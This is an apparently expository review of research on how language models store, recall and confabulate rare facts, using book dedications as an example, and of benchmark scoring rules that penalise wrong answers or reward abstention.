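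For commercial models, the evidence still depends on page views. In *The Chronicles of RIDIC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 and two small open models to write about 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models. They split each type into three groups with equal total page views, so the most-viewed group was small and the least-viewed one very large. A smaller language model then divided each response into claims and checked them against Wikipedia.

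The table shows the share of GPT-5's English claims that the evidence supported. For evidence, the checker used either the entity's own Wikipedia article or that article plus search results from the rest of Wikipedia.

| Type | Most viewed, own article | Least viewed, own article | Most viewed, with search | Least viewed, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 74% | 50% | 66% | 53% |
| Disasters | 88% | 63% | 76% | 62% |
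| Cars | 77% | 63% | 67% | 59% |

GPT-5 did worse on less popular entities every time, but the gap roughly halved when the checker had more evidence. Articles on obscure rivers are short, so some claims that looked false may have been true but missing from the article. But the extra pages may have caused the checker to make mistakes, since they lowered the scores for popular entities too, so it is hard to say which gap is more accurate.

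The bottom group wasn't especially obscure. It included the River Yare in England and a 1977 earthquake in Romania, and the researchers left out entities with very short articles. They also found that popularity measures often differ. For natural disasters, the correlation between English and Chinese page views was only 0.16.

Checking only the length of each river avoided the problem of missing evidence. GPT-5's average error was 10% for the most viewed rivers, 4% for the middle group and 17% for the least viewed. For Llama 3 8B, the figures were 7%, 11% and 63%. GPT-5 gave a length for fewer of the least viewed rivers, so its average error may have been lower partly because it left out uncertain lengths.

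### A forecast about model size

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts well. Among Natural Questions items with fewer than 100 joint documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the model grew tenfold. They extended this line and concluded that matching human accuracy would take more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM had. (The paper's introduction mentions a figure a thousand times smaller.)

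This target was demanding because the people had the background text in front of them and BLOOM didn't. But models have since improved on obscure facts much faster than the line implied. In Pan and colleagues' test of facts on which sources disagree, the smallest Qwen3.5 model (2 billion parameters) failed to recall any accepted answer to 81% of the questions. The 397-billion-parameter version, only about twice the size of the largest BLOOM, failed on 8.5%.

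Calderon and colleagues estimate that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 have encoded 95–98% of the Wikipedia facts they tested, though the models can't always recall them. The forecast now looks far too pessimistic, although these tests used different questions and so don't refute it directly.

One likely reason is that the BLOOM models all learned from the same text, so the line shows only the effect of size. Developers have since also used far more text. Kandpal and colleagues wrote that a fivefold increase would usually bring small gains, but their own results suggest a gain of about 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents, or about 7 points for a fivefold increase. That isn't negligible, and it would add to any gain from size.

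The relationship may also not be a straight line. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) examined how well models recall scholarly references and found that an S-shaped curve fits better:

recall quality = S(a + b × log(parameters) + c × log(topic frequency))

S is a function that rises slowly from 0, then steeply, then levels off near 1. The constants a, b and c are fitted to the data. On the lowest part of the curve, models produce correctly formatted but made-up references. The curve explained about 60% of the variation among 16 models and also held across a wider set of 38. A straight line fitted near the bottom of such a curve would greatly overestimate the size needed to reach the top.

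The curve could also explain an old disagreement about whether larger models know more rare facts. On PopQA's 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the best GPT-3 model scored 19%. Mallen and colleagues concluded that size mainly helps with popular facts. *LMEnt* found the same in models of up to a billion parameters, where size made little difference to accuracy on facts with fewer than 100 joint mentions. Those models may have been too small to get past the flat part of the curve for rare facts.

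### Why no fixed number of mentions is enough

If recall depends on size and frequency together, the number of mentions a model needs must depend on its size. If b and c in the formula are equal, for example, a model with ten times as many parameters would do as well with a tenth as many mentions. A claim such as "models learn a fact after 100 mentions" could therefore be true only of one particular model, and only on average.

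The timing of the mentions matters too. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, took partly trained OLMo models and resumed their pretraining, adding passages about invented subjects such as the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, some appeared ten times in the same words, and some appeared ten times in different words. There were 100 training steps between repetitions. (A step is one update of the parameters, based on a batch of text.)

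Each time a passage appeared, the probability the model gave the right words jumped, then began to fall. The fall was steep at first and then slowed, and each doubling of the time since the last mention erased about the same share of the gain. A model learns a fact only if the gains build up faster than it forgets them.

Chang and colleagues therefore propose that a model can learn a fact only if the gap between mentions is short enough. Suppose pretraining takes 500,000 steps and a model loses everything it gained from one mention within 30,000 steps. With 20 evenly spaced mentions, a fact would come up every 25,000 steps and the model would gradually learn it, but with only ten, it would come up every 50,000 steps and the model would start from nothing each time.

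On this account, adding a lot of text about other subjects could cause a model to lose a fact even though its exposure count hadn't changed. The count also doesn't reflect when in training the mentions appeared. The finished model will probably recall a fact better after ten mentions close together near the end of training than after ten near the beginning.

The limit varies between models. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo gained more from each mention than the 1-billion-parameter version. When the researchers cut the batch size to a sixteenth, the model forgot much faster. They estimated the limit by extending a fitted line, so nobody has observed a model reach it with real facts.

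Other results suggest that a strict limit is too simple. *LMEnt* checked its largest model every 20,000 steps. Between checks, the model learned roughly 8% of the facts that came up 1–10 times and forgot roughly 5% of those that came up more than 1,000 times. Some of these changes may just be answers that were already close to switching between right and wrong.

Forgetting may not be complete either. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), models that could no longer answer any question about a fact still kept roughly 69% of the original increase in the fact's probability.

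The wording of the mentions also affects what a model retains. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, repeating identical text produced larger immediate gains than varied text but faster forgetting, so by the end it was no better. Ten copies of one press release therefore probably help a model retain a fact less than ten independently written articles do, although both would be counted as ten mentions. *LMEnt* also found that for common facts, the model did slightly better when passages used the full names of both entities rather than a pronoun or a description.

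Whether a model answers correctly can also depend on which name the question uses. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models about 14,672 facts, using different names for the same entity. Pythia-12B, an open model, correctly identified David Guetta as a DJ, but identified him as an actor when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. Sometimes the less official name worked better. The model answered baseball when asked what sport José García Castro played, but correctly answered football when asked about Pepillo II, the name he played under.

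Small changes in spelling had little effect, while abbreviations and pseudonyms often changed the result. Accuracy could be predicted both from how often the particular name appeared and from how often all of the entity's names appeared in total. When the question used the title of the entity's Wikipedia article, only the total seemed to matter. Researchers should therefore count mentions under every name but use the most common name in the question.

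Models can learn some facts less well than others even when they see them equally often. In *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, He, Wang and Wang (2024) trained models on 46 million facts from Wikidata, each written in the same short format. The training method repeated difficult facts more often than easy ones, so the models should have seen facts about obscure entities at least as often as the rest. They still learned the facts about obscure entities less well, probably because a new fact is easier to learn when the model already knows a lot about the entity.

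How quickly a model learns rare facts may also depend on the numerical precision used in training. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports that storing numbers with only four bits, which makes training cheaper, slows the learning of rare facts. So far this result comes only from experiments using invented biographies and models with fewer than 100 million parameters.

### Why counting fails for dedications

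Mentions of book dedications are harder to count than mentions of birthplaces or capitals. Many dedications give only a first name, such as "For Anna". An entity linker can't match that Anna to a database entry, and a search for the book's title together with "Anna" would also find every review that mentions a character or reader named Anna. The share of matching documents that state the dedication would probably be far below the 33% that Kandpal and colleagues found for quiz questions.

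A full name can be misleading too. If a novelist dedicated a book to her husband, dozens of short biographies may list the book and name the husband without mentioning the dedication. The joint count would be high even if the exposure count were zero.

Counting joint mentions can also miss places where the fact is stated. A dedication page usually doesn't repeat the book's title, which is on an earlier page. If a developer splits the book into passages for training, the title and the dedicatee's name may end up in different passages. If the whole novel is instead treated as one document, every name in it counts as mentioned with the title.

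A count of zero is just as hard to interpret. The document that states the dedication may be missing from the searchable collection, or it may be there in a form the search can't match. Nishida and colleagues had to discard zero-count cases for similar reasons, which left only about 14% of their questions for the frequency analysis.

With an open model, a slower method works better. The researcher can search the training text for a distinctive sentence from the book's first chapter and, if it appears, look for the dedication just before that chapter. The researcher can also search for the title together with "dedicated to". Few books will produce more than a handful of results, so it is practical to read them all and count only those that name the right person.

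Even then, it is safer to sort books into broad groups than to rely on exact counts. The groups could be no known statements of the dedication, one to five, and more than five. If a model's training text is secret, researchers have no good way to estimate the count for a single dedication. They can only compare groups of books and use control questions to check whether the model knows each book at all.

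## Telling a missing fact from one the model cannot reach

Suppose a model correctly names John Scalzi as the author of *The Consuming Fire* but gives the wrong dedicatee. The right name may be missing from its parameters, or the model may have stored the name and failed to produce it. Supplying a missing fact takes more training text, a larger model or a search tool, while a better question or more post-training might bring out a stored one.

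A single wrong answer can't show whether the model lacks a fact or just can't reach it, partly because models usually choose their words with some randomness. If a model gives the right name 30% of the time, one try will miss it 70% of the time, but eight tries will all miss it only about 6% of the time. Even eight wrong answers show only that this particular question doesn't get the name from the model, which may still know it.

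### Testing storage and recall separately

In February 2026, Calderon and colleagues released WikiProfile, a benchmark that tests storage and recall separately. It has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and ten questions about each. One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. The questions take five forms:

| Test | What the model sees | Right answer |
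|---|---|---|
| Completing the passage | The Wikipedia text, cut off just before Paterson's name | Bobby Paterson |
| Question after the passage | The same text, then a question about the bassist | Bobby Paterson |
| Direct question | A question about who the band's founding bassist was | Bobby Paterson |
| Reversed question | A question about which band Paterson formed with the three musicians | Love and Money |
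| Multiple choice | A direct or reversed question with four options | As above |

The direct and reversed questions each come in two wordings, one close to the Wikipedia text and one conversational. Each of these four questions also has a multiple-choice version. Each of 13 models answered every question eight times with reasoning (writing out intermediate text before the answer) and eight times without. Another language model graded the roughly 4.5 million answers.

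A question's grade leaves out refusals and answers that are too vague to mark:

grade = right answers ÷ (right answers + wrong answers)

A model passes a question if its grade is above 50%. A fact counts as encoded if, with reasoning off, the model passes at least one of the two tests that include the passage. The passage resembles the text the model probably learned from, so the model has a good chance of reproducing whatever it stored. Reasoning is off because it could let the model work out the answer from other facts. A fact counts as known if the model passes all four plain questions.

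These definitions produce five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile for three of the models:

| Profile | Encoded? | Known? | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without reasoning | 61.6 | 72.2 | 36.2 |
| Recall with reasoning | Yes | Only with reasoning | 21.5 | 14.9 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | 12.2 | 10.9 | 31.6 |
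| Inference without encoding | No | Only with reasoning | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | No | No | 4.0 | 1.6 | 23.1 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95–98% of the facts. Without reasoning, GPT-5 failed to recall 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 26%. (The paper's introduction gives this range as 25–33%.) Reasoning recovered 40–65% of these encoded but unrecalled facts in models trained to reason. It recovered no more than 20% of the facts that a model hadn't encoded, which suggests that the encoding test measures something real.

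The difference between encoding and recall was greatest for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded but only 63.3% of the obscure ones. For every obscure fact it had not encoded, it had encoded about six that it couldn't recall without reasoning. Reasoning reduced the gap in recall between popular and obscure facts from 21 percentage points to 12.5.

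Reversed questions were also harder. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts when asked directly and 74% when the questions were reversed. Earlier researchers named this pattern the reversal curse and often explained it as a failure to learn the connection in both directions. The multiple-choice results count against that explanation. Nine of the 13 models did better on reversed questions than on direct ones when they could see the options, so they could often recognise an answer they couldn't produce.

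### How the definitions affect the results

Part of the gap between encoded and known facts comes from the scoring. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it passes either of two tests, but counts as knowing it only if it answers all four questions correctly. If a model had an independent 90% chance of getting each test or question right, it would appear to have encoded 99% of the facts but to know only 66%.

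Real results are not independent, since a model that passes one wording will usually pass the other, so the true effect is smaller but still large. GPT-5 failed to recall 35% of its encoded facts under the strict definition, but only 17% counting direct questions alone. The 17% is the relevant figure for someone who wants to know whether a model can name a dedicatee.

Leaving refusals out of the grade is a bigger problem for rarely mentioned facts than for WikiProfile, where fewer than 5% of answers were refusals or too vague to mark. A model that named the right dedicatee once and declined to answer seven times would get 100%. Reporting refusals separately and requiring a minimum number of right answers would be better.

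### Facts outside Wikipedia

Calderon and colleagues deliberately picked facts that models were likely to have encoded, and they used Wikipedia because developers probably favour it in training. The 95–98% is therefore not an estimate for facts in general. Many websites copy Wikipedia, so even a detail from one of its least-viewed pages may appear in training text several times. But a book's dedication may appear nowhere else, and if the developer didn't train on that page, the model has nothing to recall. Pan and colleagues were looking for sources that disagree, so even the obscure facts they collected had at least two sources each.

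The passage, typically about 100 words long in WikiProfile, may also help a model guess a fact it has never seen. Calderon and colleagues tried to remove guessable facts, and the smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, passed the encoding test for only 14% of the remaining ones, so the passages rarely reveal the answer. A larger model could guess correctly more often, though, because it can make better use of subtle clues. Researchers could measure this with passages about events that happened after the model's training ended, because the model could pass on those only by guessing.

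A dedication provides a stricter version of the encoding test. The researcher can give the model a book's title and copyright pages, followed by the word "For", and see whether it continues with the right name. These pages contain almost no clues about the dedicatee, so a right answer would be strong evidence that the model has stored the name. A wrong answer would be weaker evidence that it hasn't, since the model may have learned the name from an interview and fail to recall it from this prompt.

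### Right answers that rank low

*The Alignment Paradox* seems at first to contradict the idea that models store most rare facts. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to which smaller models gave an average probability of at least 95% per token. They checked where each model ranked the right answer's first token among all possible first tokens. For errors on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, that token was outside the top 100 in 34.7% of cases for Mistral 7B and 19.0% for Qwen3 8B. For errors on TriviaQA, the figure was below 9% for both models.

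Huang and colleagues conclude that the models lack many of the rarer facts. This is plausible and consistent with WikiProfile, which found near-complete storage only in the largest models. Gemma 3 4B and 12B, one smaller and one larger than the models Huang and colleagues tested, hadn't encoded 57% and 35% of the Wikipedia facts.

A low rank still doesn't prove that a fact is missing. Sok, Yeom and colleagues tested this in *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) by supplying the first token of the right answer and letting the model continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors across 16 open models. It corrected about two-thirds of the errors where the model had ranked that token second to fifth, and just under a third where the token ranked below the top thousand.

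The token is also a clue. If a model has to name the dedicatee of Chinua Achebe's *Hopes and Impediments* and the researcher supplies "Michael", far fewer people are left to choose from. Sok and colleagues therefore compared right starts with wrong ones of the same type to which the model had given equal probability. Models continued the right starts more confidently, so they must have had some information about the answer beyond the token. This doesn't show that every corrected answer had been stored.

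### Hidden knowledge

A model may also hold information that repeated questions never bring out. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three open models about 1,700 questions, such as who someone married or who wrote a particular book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They measured knowledge by how well a model's scores separate right answers from wrong ones:

knowledge = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

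The study measures a model's knowledge in two ways. The external measure scores each answer using the probabilities the model assigns to words, while the internal measure uses a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity. If the internal measure is better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, the model has hidden knowledge. The internal measure did better by an average of 40% in relative terms, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B.

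For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 tries. Luck is unlikely to explain this, because with 50 wrong candidates, for example, the right answer would come first by chance only about 2% of the time. But the classifier had trained on other questions of the same four types, so it may have partly learned what a plausible author or spouse looks like. Outsiders can't use this method on most commercial models, because it requires access to their internal activity.

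Further training offers another way to uncover stored facts. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three open models for answering factual questions correctly, then tested them on different facts. After this training, the models correctly answered 6–13% of the test questions they had previously gotten wrong in all 128 samples. They correctly answered about 52% of the questions for which 9–16 of the 128 samples had been right. Some of the 6–13% may be lucky guesses, but the models had probably stored at least a few of those facts.

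On SimpleQA, which asks about more obscure facts, accuracy stayed at about 4–5% after the training. The models may lack most of the answers, or they may have produced right answers too rarely during training for the rewards to have any effect.

### Recovering answers by rewording

Rewording the question is much easier than these methods, and it works on commercial models. Kim and colleagues took questions that Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B got wrong and asked them again with different wordings, instructions and sampling settings. At least one variation produced the right answer for 62% of the errors. For another 36%, none did and the model never expressed uncertainty. The researchers attribute the 62% to inconsistent use of facts the model can reach, and the 36% to facts that are probably missing from the model's memory or inaccessible. The 36% is an upper limit, since a wording they didn't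 try might have worked.

Calderon and colleagues, by contrast, found that wording had no significant effect in any of 104 comparisons. The two results are compatible, because even if no style of question is better than another on average, ten attempts give a model more chances to be right than one. Among the errors that Kim and colleagues could correct, only about 13–17% of the typical question's rewordings produced a right answer.

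Ten attempts also give the model ten chances to guess correctly. If a blind guess succeeds 5% of the time and the guesses are independent, at least one of ten will be right about 40% of the time. A single right answer is therefore good evidence of storage only when the answer is hard to guess. It would be very weak evidence for a dedication to the author's spouse, which is easy to guess.

Kim and colleagues also told the models to say so if they didn't know. Errors that persisted without any sign of uncertainty fell from 36% to 4%, and expressions of uncertainty accounted for almost all of the drop. The share that some variation could correct hardly changed. Letting the models abstain seems to help mainly with facts they can't reach.

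### How reasoning brings out a fact

Reasoning helps with questions like these, which is odd because there is nothing to work out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) identified two causes in Gemini 2.5 Flash. One is extra computation. When they replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on SimpleQA Verified was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. The model's actual reasoning raised accuracy further.

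The other cause is that related facts help the model reach the one it needs. The model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning, but got it right when it reasoned and listed the kings in order. It also answered correctly without reasoning when the researchers gave it the related facts from that list but not the answer.

A model can also invent these related facts. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of final answers were right when every fact the researchers checked in the reasoning was true, and 26.4% were right when at least one was false. Some of this difference probably arises because harder questions lead to more errors in both the reasoning and the final answer, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question.

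If a model is asked who a book is dedicated to, its reasoning might list the author's relatives, friends and editors. The list could help the model recall the right person, or it could just give it fewer names to guess from. A right answer after such a list is therefore weaker evidence that the model had stored the fact than the same answer without reasoning.

A wrong answer after reasoning doesn't prove that the fact is missing either. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models don't reason in the way that best helps recall unless they are prompted or trained to. Calderon and colleagues prompted Gemma 3 models, which had no special training in reasoning, to work step by step. The models became more likely to answer correctly at least once in eight tries, but less likely to be right consistently.

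### A procedure for diagnosing wrong answers

A researcher can combine these methods by changing one thing at a time and starting a new conversation for each attempt. Search comes last because it adds information from outside the model.

| Change | If the answer becomes right | If it stays wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the question about ten times | The model can reach the fact unreliably, or it guessed | Wording is probably not the problem |
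| Reverse the question | The model connects the two names, but not in the direction first asked | Little, because reversed questions are often harder |
| Offer four choices | The model recognises the answer, or ruled out the others | The fact is more likely to be missing |
| Allow reasoning | The model probably stored the fact, or inferred it | The fact is more likely to be missing, but this isn't proof |
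| Allow search | The model found the fact in a document | It didn't find the right page, or misread it |

A reversed question about a dedication, such as "Which book is dedicated to Michael Thelwell?", may have several right answers, because other authors could have dedicated books to him. Adding that the book is an essay collection by Achebe fixes this, but it leaves so few candidates that a model could easily guess correctly. Calderon and colleagues found the same ambiguity in a question about which film premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, and fixed it by adding the director's name.

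The wrong options in a multiple-choice question should be people with similar links to the author, such as the dedicatees of Achebe's other books. Otherwise a model might choose Thelwell because he is the only person on the list it associates with Achebe. Guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so a model that answers correctly for 55% of books probably recognises about 40% of the dedicatees.

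Every step also needs a guessing rate for comparison, and books published after the model's training ended can provide one. Suppose rewording the question produces at least one right answer for 30 of 100 older books and for 12 of 100 new ones with similar kinds of dedicatee. The model probably reached a stored fact for about 20 of the older books, since lucky guesses would produce a right answer for roughly 12% of the other 80. The researcher can't tell which 20, so the procedure is more reliable for a set of books than for any single one.

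### What search changes

Results with search belong in a separate column from closed-book results. No study seems to have compared models with and without search on facts chosen because they rarely appear in text.

The closest evidence comes from *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, which tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on writing reference entries for papers. When the models searched, they got 84.2% of the details right overall. For recent papers, which have had less time to accumulate mentions, they got only 65% right, even though all three models searched more than 97% of the time. GPT-5 skipped the search for 49 entries, nearly all of them for popular papers, and got 85.1% of those details right from memory.

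A model's accuracy on facts that change over time can depend heavily on its search tool. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered 48.6% of questions correctly without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's own search. With two other search tools it scored 36.1% and 41.0%, worse than with no search.

It also matters whether the model opens the pages it finds. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) reports that search raised accuracy by 27 to 42 percentage points, not counting refusals. But when open models answered sports questions from the short extracts in the search results, 20% of their answers were out of date, compared with 2% when they cited a page they had opened. The 2% figure is based on only 48 answers. Dedications don't go out of date, but an extract will rarely include one. A model would usually have to open a preview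 or scan of the book, and many books don't have one online.

Outside information is the right kind of help for errors that persist through every rewording, but Kim and colleagues found that methods which supply it corrected only about 20% of such errors. They suggest that the information often didn't include the missing fact.

Researchers should therefore record which pages the model opened and compare its answers with and without search, question by question. Suppose a model correctly names 80 of 200 dedicatees from memory and 140 with search. If ten of the original 80 answers became wrong, search corrected 70 errors and introduced ten, but the totals alone would show only a net gain of 60.

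## Scoring right answers, wrong answers and refusals

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions about book dedications, and each knows 40 of the answers. On the remaining 60, the first model guesses and gets three right, while the second says it doesn't know. The first model scores higher on plain accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, by 43% to 40%, even though it gives 57 wrong names and the second gives none.

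The same thing happens with other metrics. Under accuracy, wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it, however unlikely it is to be right.

### How accuracy scores encourage guessing

In 2025 Kalai and colleagues argued that this kind of grading helps explain why models still confabulate after post-training, a problem the singleton bounds don't cover. Developers use benchmark scores to choose between training methods and model versions. A method that makes a model admit ignorance more often usually lowers its accuracy, which gives developers a reason to drop the method.

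"Why Language Models Hallucinate" looked at ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors, so an invented answer could score higher than an honest refusal.

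In their 2026 *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, first with the bare question and then with an instruction to guess if unsure:

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

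With the bare question, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. With the instruction to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. It answered about another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 percentage points. Fewer than one in ten of the extra answers were right, so most of its abstentions had been sensible.

They also tried a simple way to reduce errors in four leading models. Each model answered a question twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, but raised its average score from 0.05 to 0.28 with a point deducted for each wrong answer. Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern.

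These results show that scoring by accuracy gives developers a reason to prefer models that guess, but not how much it has influenced them. GPT-5-mini is some evidence that the influence is limited, since OpenAI released it even though it abstained on 63% of the questions, which lowered its accuracy.

### Setting a confidence target

As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in the question to answer only if its confidence is above a target, t. A right answer scores 1 point, abstaining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t ÷ (1 − t).

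To see why this works, let p be the model's chance of being right. If it answers, its expected score is:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − t, which is positive, makes the right-hand side p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p − t. So answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when p is greater than t. For a model that is 60% confident of a dedicatee, the expected score for answering is 0.2 points when t is 0.5 and −0.6 when t is 0.75.

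The table shows the total scores of the two models in the dedication example at different targets:

| Target t | Cost of a wrong answer | Model that always guesses | Model that abstains when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 43 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 1 point | −14 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 points | −128 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 9 points | −470 | 40 |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2 points. The *Nature* version gives t points for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, which is easier to explain and ranks models in the same order.

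Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in some Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state the penalty in its instructions, and that existing mainstream benchmarks should adopt the rule. If the penalty isn't stated, a model that answers readily will win when the penalty is low, and a more cautious one will win when it is high. A model given the penalty can adjust how readily it answers, so one model could score best at every penalty level.

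### Objections to confidence targets

People rarely tell a chatbot how confident it must be to answer. Kalai and colleagues accept that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use, but they argue that developers would struggle to agree on an unstated penalty. This is a good defence of the test's fairness, but a model that follows a confidence target in a test may not be equally careful when nobody mentions one, so researchers should also test models without the rule.

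Kalai and colleagues argue that web search doesn't eliminate the problem, because searches sometimes fail, and guessing is then still the best policy when answers are scored on accuracy alone. This applies especially to rarely mentioned facts, since the answer may be on a page that no search engine has indexed.

A model can also avoid all penalties by never answering. It then scores zero at every target, which beats an overconfident model when penalties are high. This is somewhat fair, because a source that is often wrong can be worse than no source. Including a round with t set to 0 exposes such a model, since wrong guesses then carry no penalty.

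A scheme with only three grades is also crude. A birthday that is wrong by one day gets the same grade as one that is wrong by six months, and a model gets no credit for saying how sure it is. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation and present their scheme as a practical improvement on right-or-wrong grading.

A target is also of little use to a model that can't judge its own chance of being right, and the evidence on whether models can is mixed. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated GPT-4o's confidence on multiple-choice questions from the probabilities it gave the options. Lower confidence predicted more errors and, when the model was allowed to abstain, more abstentions, even without a stated threshold. But *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026), which covered 12 models and 38 tasks, found that models often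 overstate their confidence when asked for it directly.

### Do models follow the target?

Leading models partly follow a stated confidence target. Kalai and colleagues tested the same four models at targets of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, and a higher target led to more abstention in all cases but one. Stating a one-point penalty also improved the scores under that penalty, from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4. At targets of 0.75 and 0.9, however, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

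Small open models hardly follow it at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of models with 3–8 billion parameters on questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. Some prompts gave only the scoring rule, and others added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained on average:

| Prompt | No target | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
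|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

Changing the number in the rule had almost no effect, although adding the line had a very large one. The models were also far too cautious at a target of 0.5, where they abstained on 93% of questions despite getting 35–61% right when they had to answer. Abstention had little room to rise from 93%, but that can't fully explain why the target mattered so little, because four other models that abstained on 38–66% of questions barely responded to it either.

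Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so they only had to compare two numbers. They still averaged only 0.04 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the target) to 1 (following it exactly), so poor self-knowledge is not the only problem. Two models with 14 billion parameters scored 0.31 and 0.46, but their abstention on ordinary questions still hardly changed with the target.

These results probably differ from Kalai and colleagues' because the models differ in capability. To show that a model is following the target, a researcher has to vary the target and check whether the model's behaviour changes with it, because a high abstention rate alone doesn't prove this.

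Developers can instead apply the target outside the model. Moon had each model answer every question, asked it whether its answer was correct, and used questions with known answers to convert the reply into a probability that the answer was right. The system then showed only answers whose probability was above t. At a target of 0.5, it answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right. With the "I abstain" line, the models answered 7% and got 82% of those right.

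How well this method works depends heavily on the questions used to tune it. When Moon tuned it on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which has many more obscure subjects, it let through too many wrong answers, and at a target of 0.75 it did worse than never answering. A filter tuned on well-known facts may therefore fail on rarely mentioned ones.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate checker to decide which of Qwen3-14B's answers to show. With the checker, the model answered 30.9% of TriviaQA questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. With a simpler confidence filter, it answered 20.2%, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. On a second dataset, NQ-Open, the checker scored better than the filter but worse than a model that never answers. Training the model itself to abstain did not consistently improve results.

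### Formulas used by SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience

For SimpleQA, let C be the number of correct answers, I the number of incorrect ones and N the total number of questions, including those not attempted. Besides accuracy, which is C ÷ N, Wei and colleagues report:

accuracy given an attempt = C ÷ (C + I)

F-score = 2C ÷ (N + C + I)

The F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy and accuracy given an attempt, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low. SimpleQA Verified uses the same grades and reports the F-score as its main result.

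The F-score still rewards some guessing. An extra answer with probability p of being right adds an average of 2p to the top of the fraction and 1 to the bottom, so it tends to raise the score when p is more than half the current F-score. That threshold is 30% for a model with an F-score of 60%, but only 4% for a weak model with an F-score of 8%.

AA-Omniscience comes from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. It adds a fourth grade for partly correct answers. If P is the number of partly correct answers and A the number of abstentions, then:

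hallucination rate = I ÷ (I + P + A)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (C − I) ÷ N

The Index subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so it matches a confidence target of 0.5. It ranges from −100 to 100.

These are the scores of the two models in the dedication example and a third that knows very little:

| | Always guesses | Abstains when unsure | Knows little, rarely answers |
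|---|---|---|---|
| Right, wrong, abstained | 43, 57, 0 | 40, 0, 60 | 5, 1, 94 |
| Accuracy | 43% | 40% | 5% |
| Accuracy given an attempt | 43% | 100% | 83% |
| F-score | 43% | 57% | 9% |
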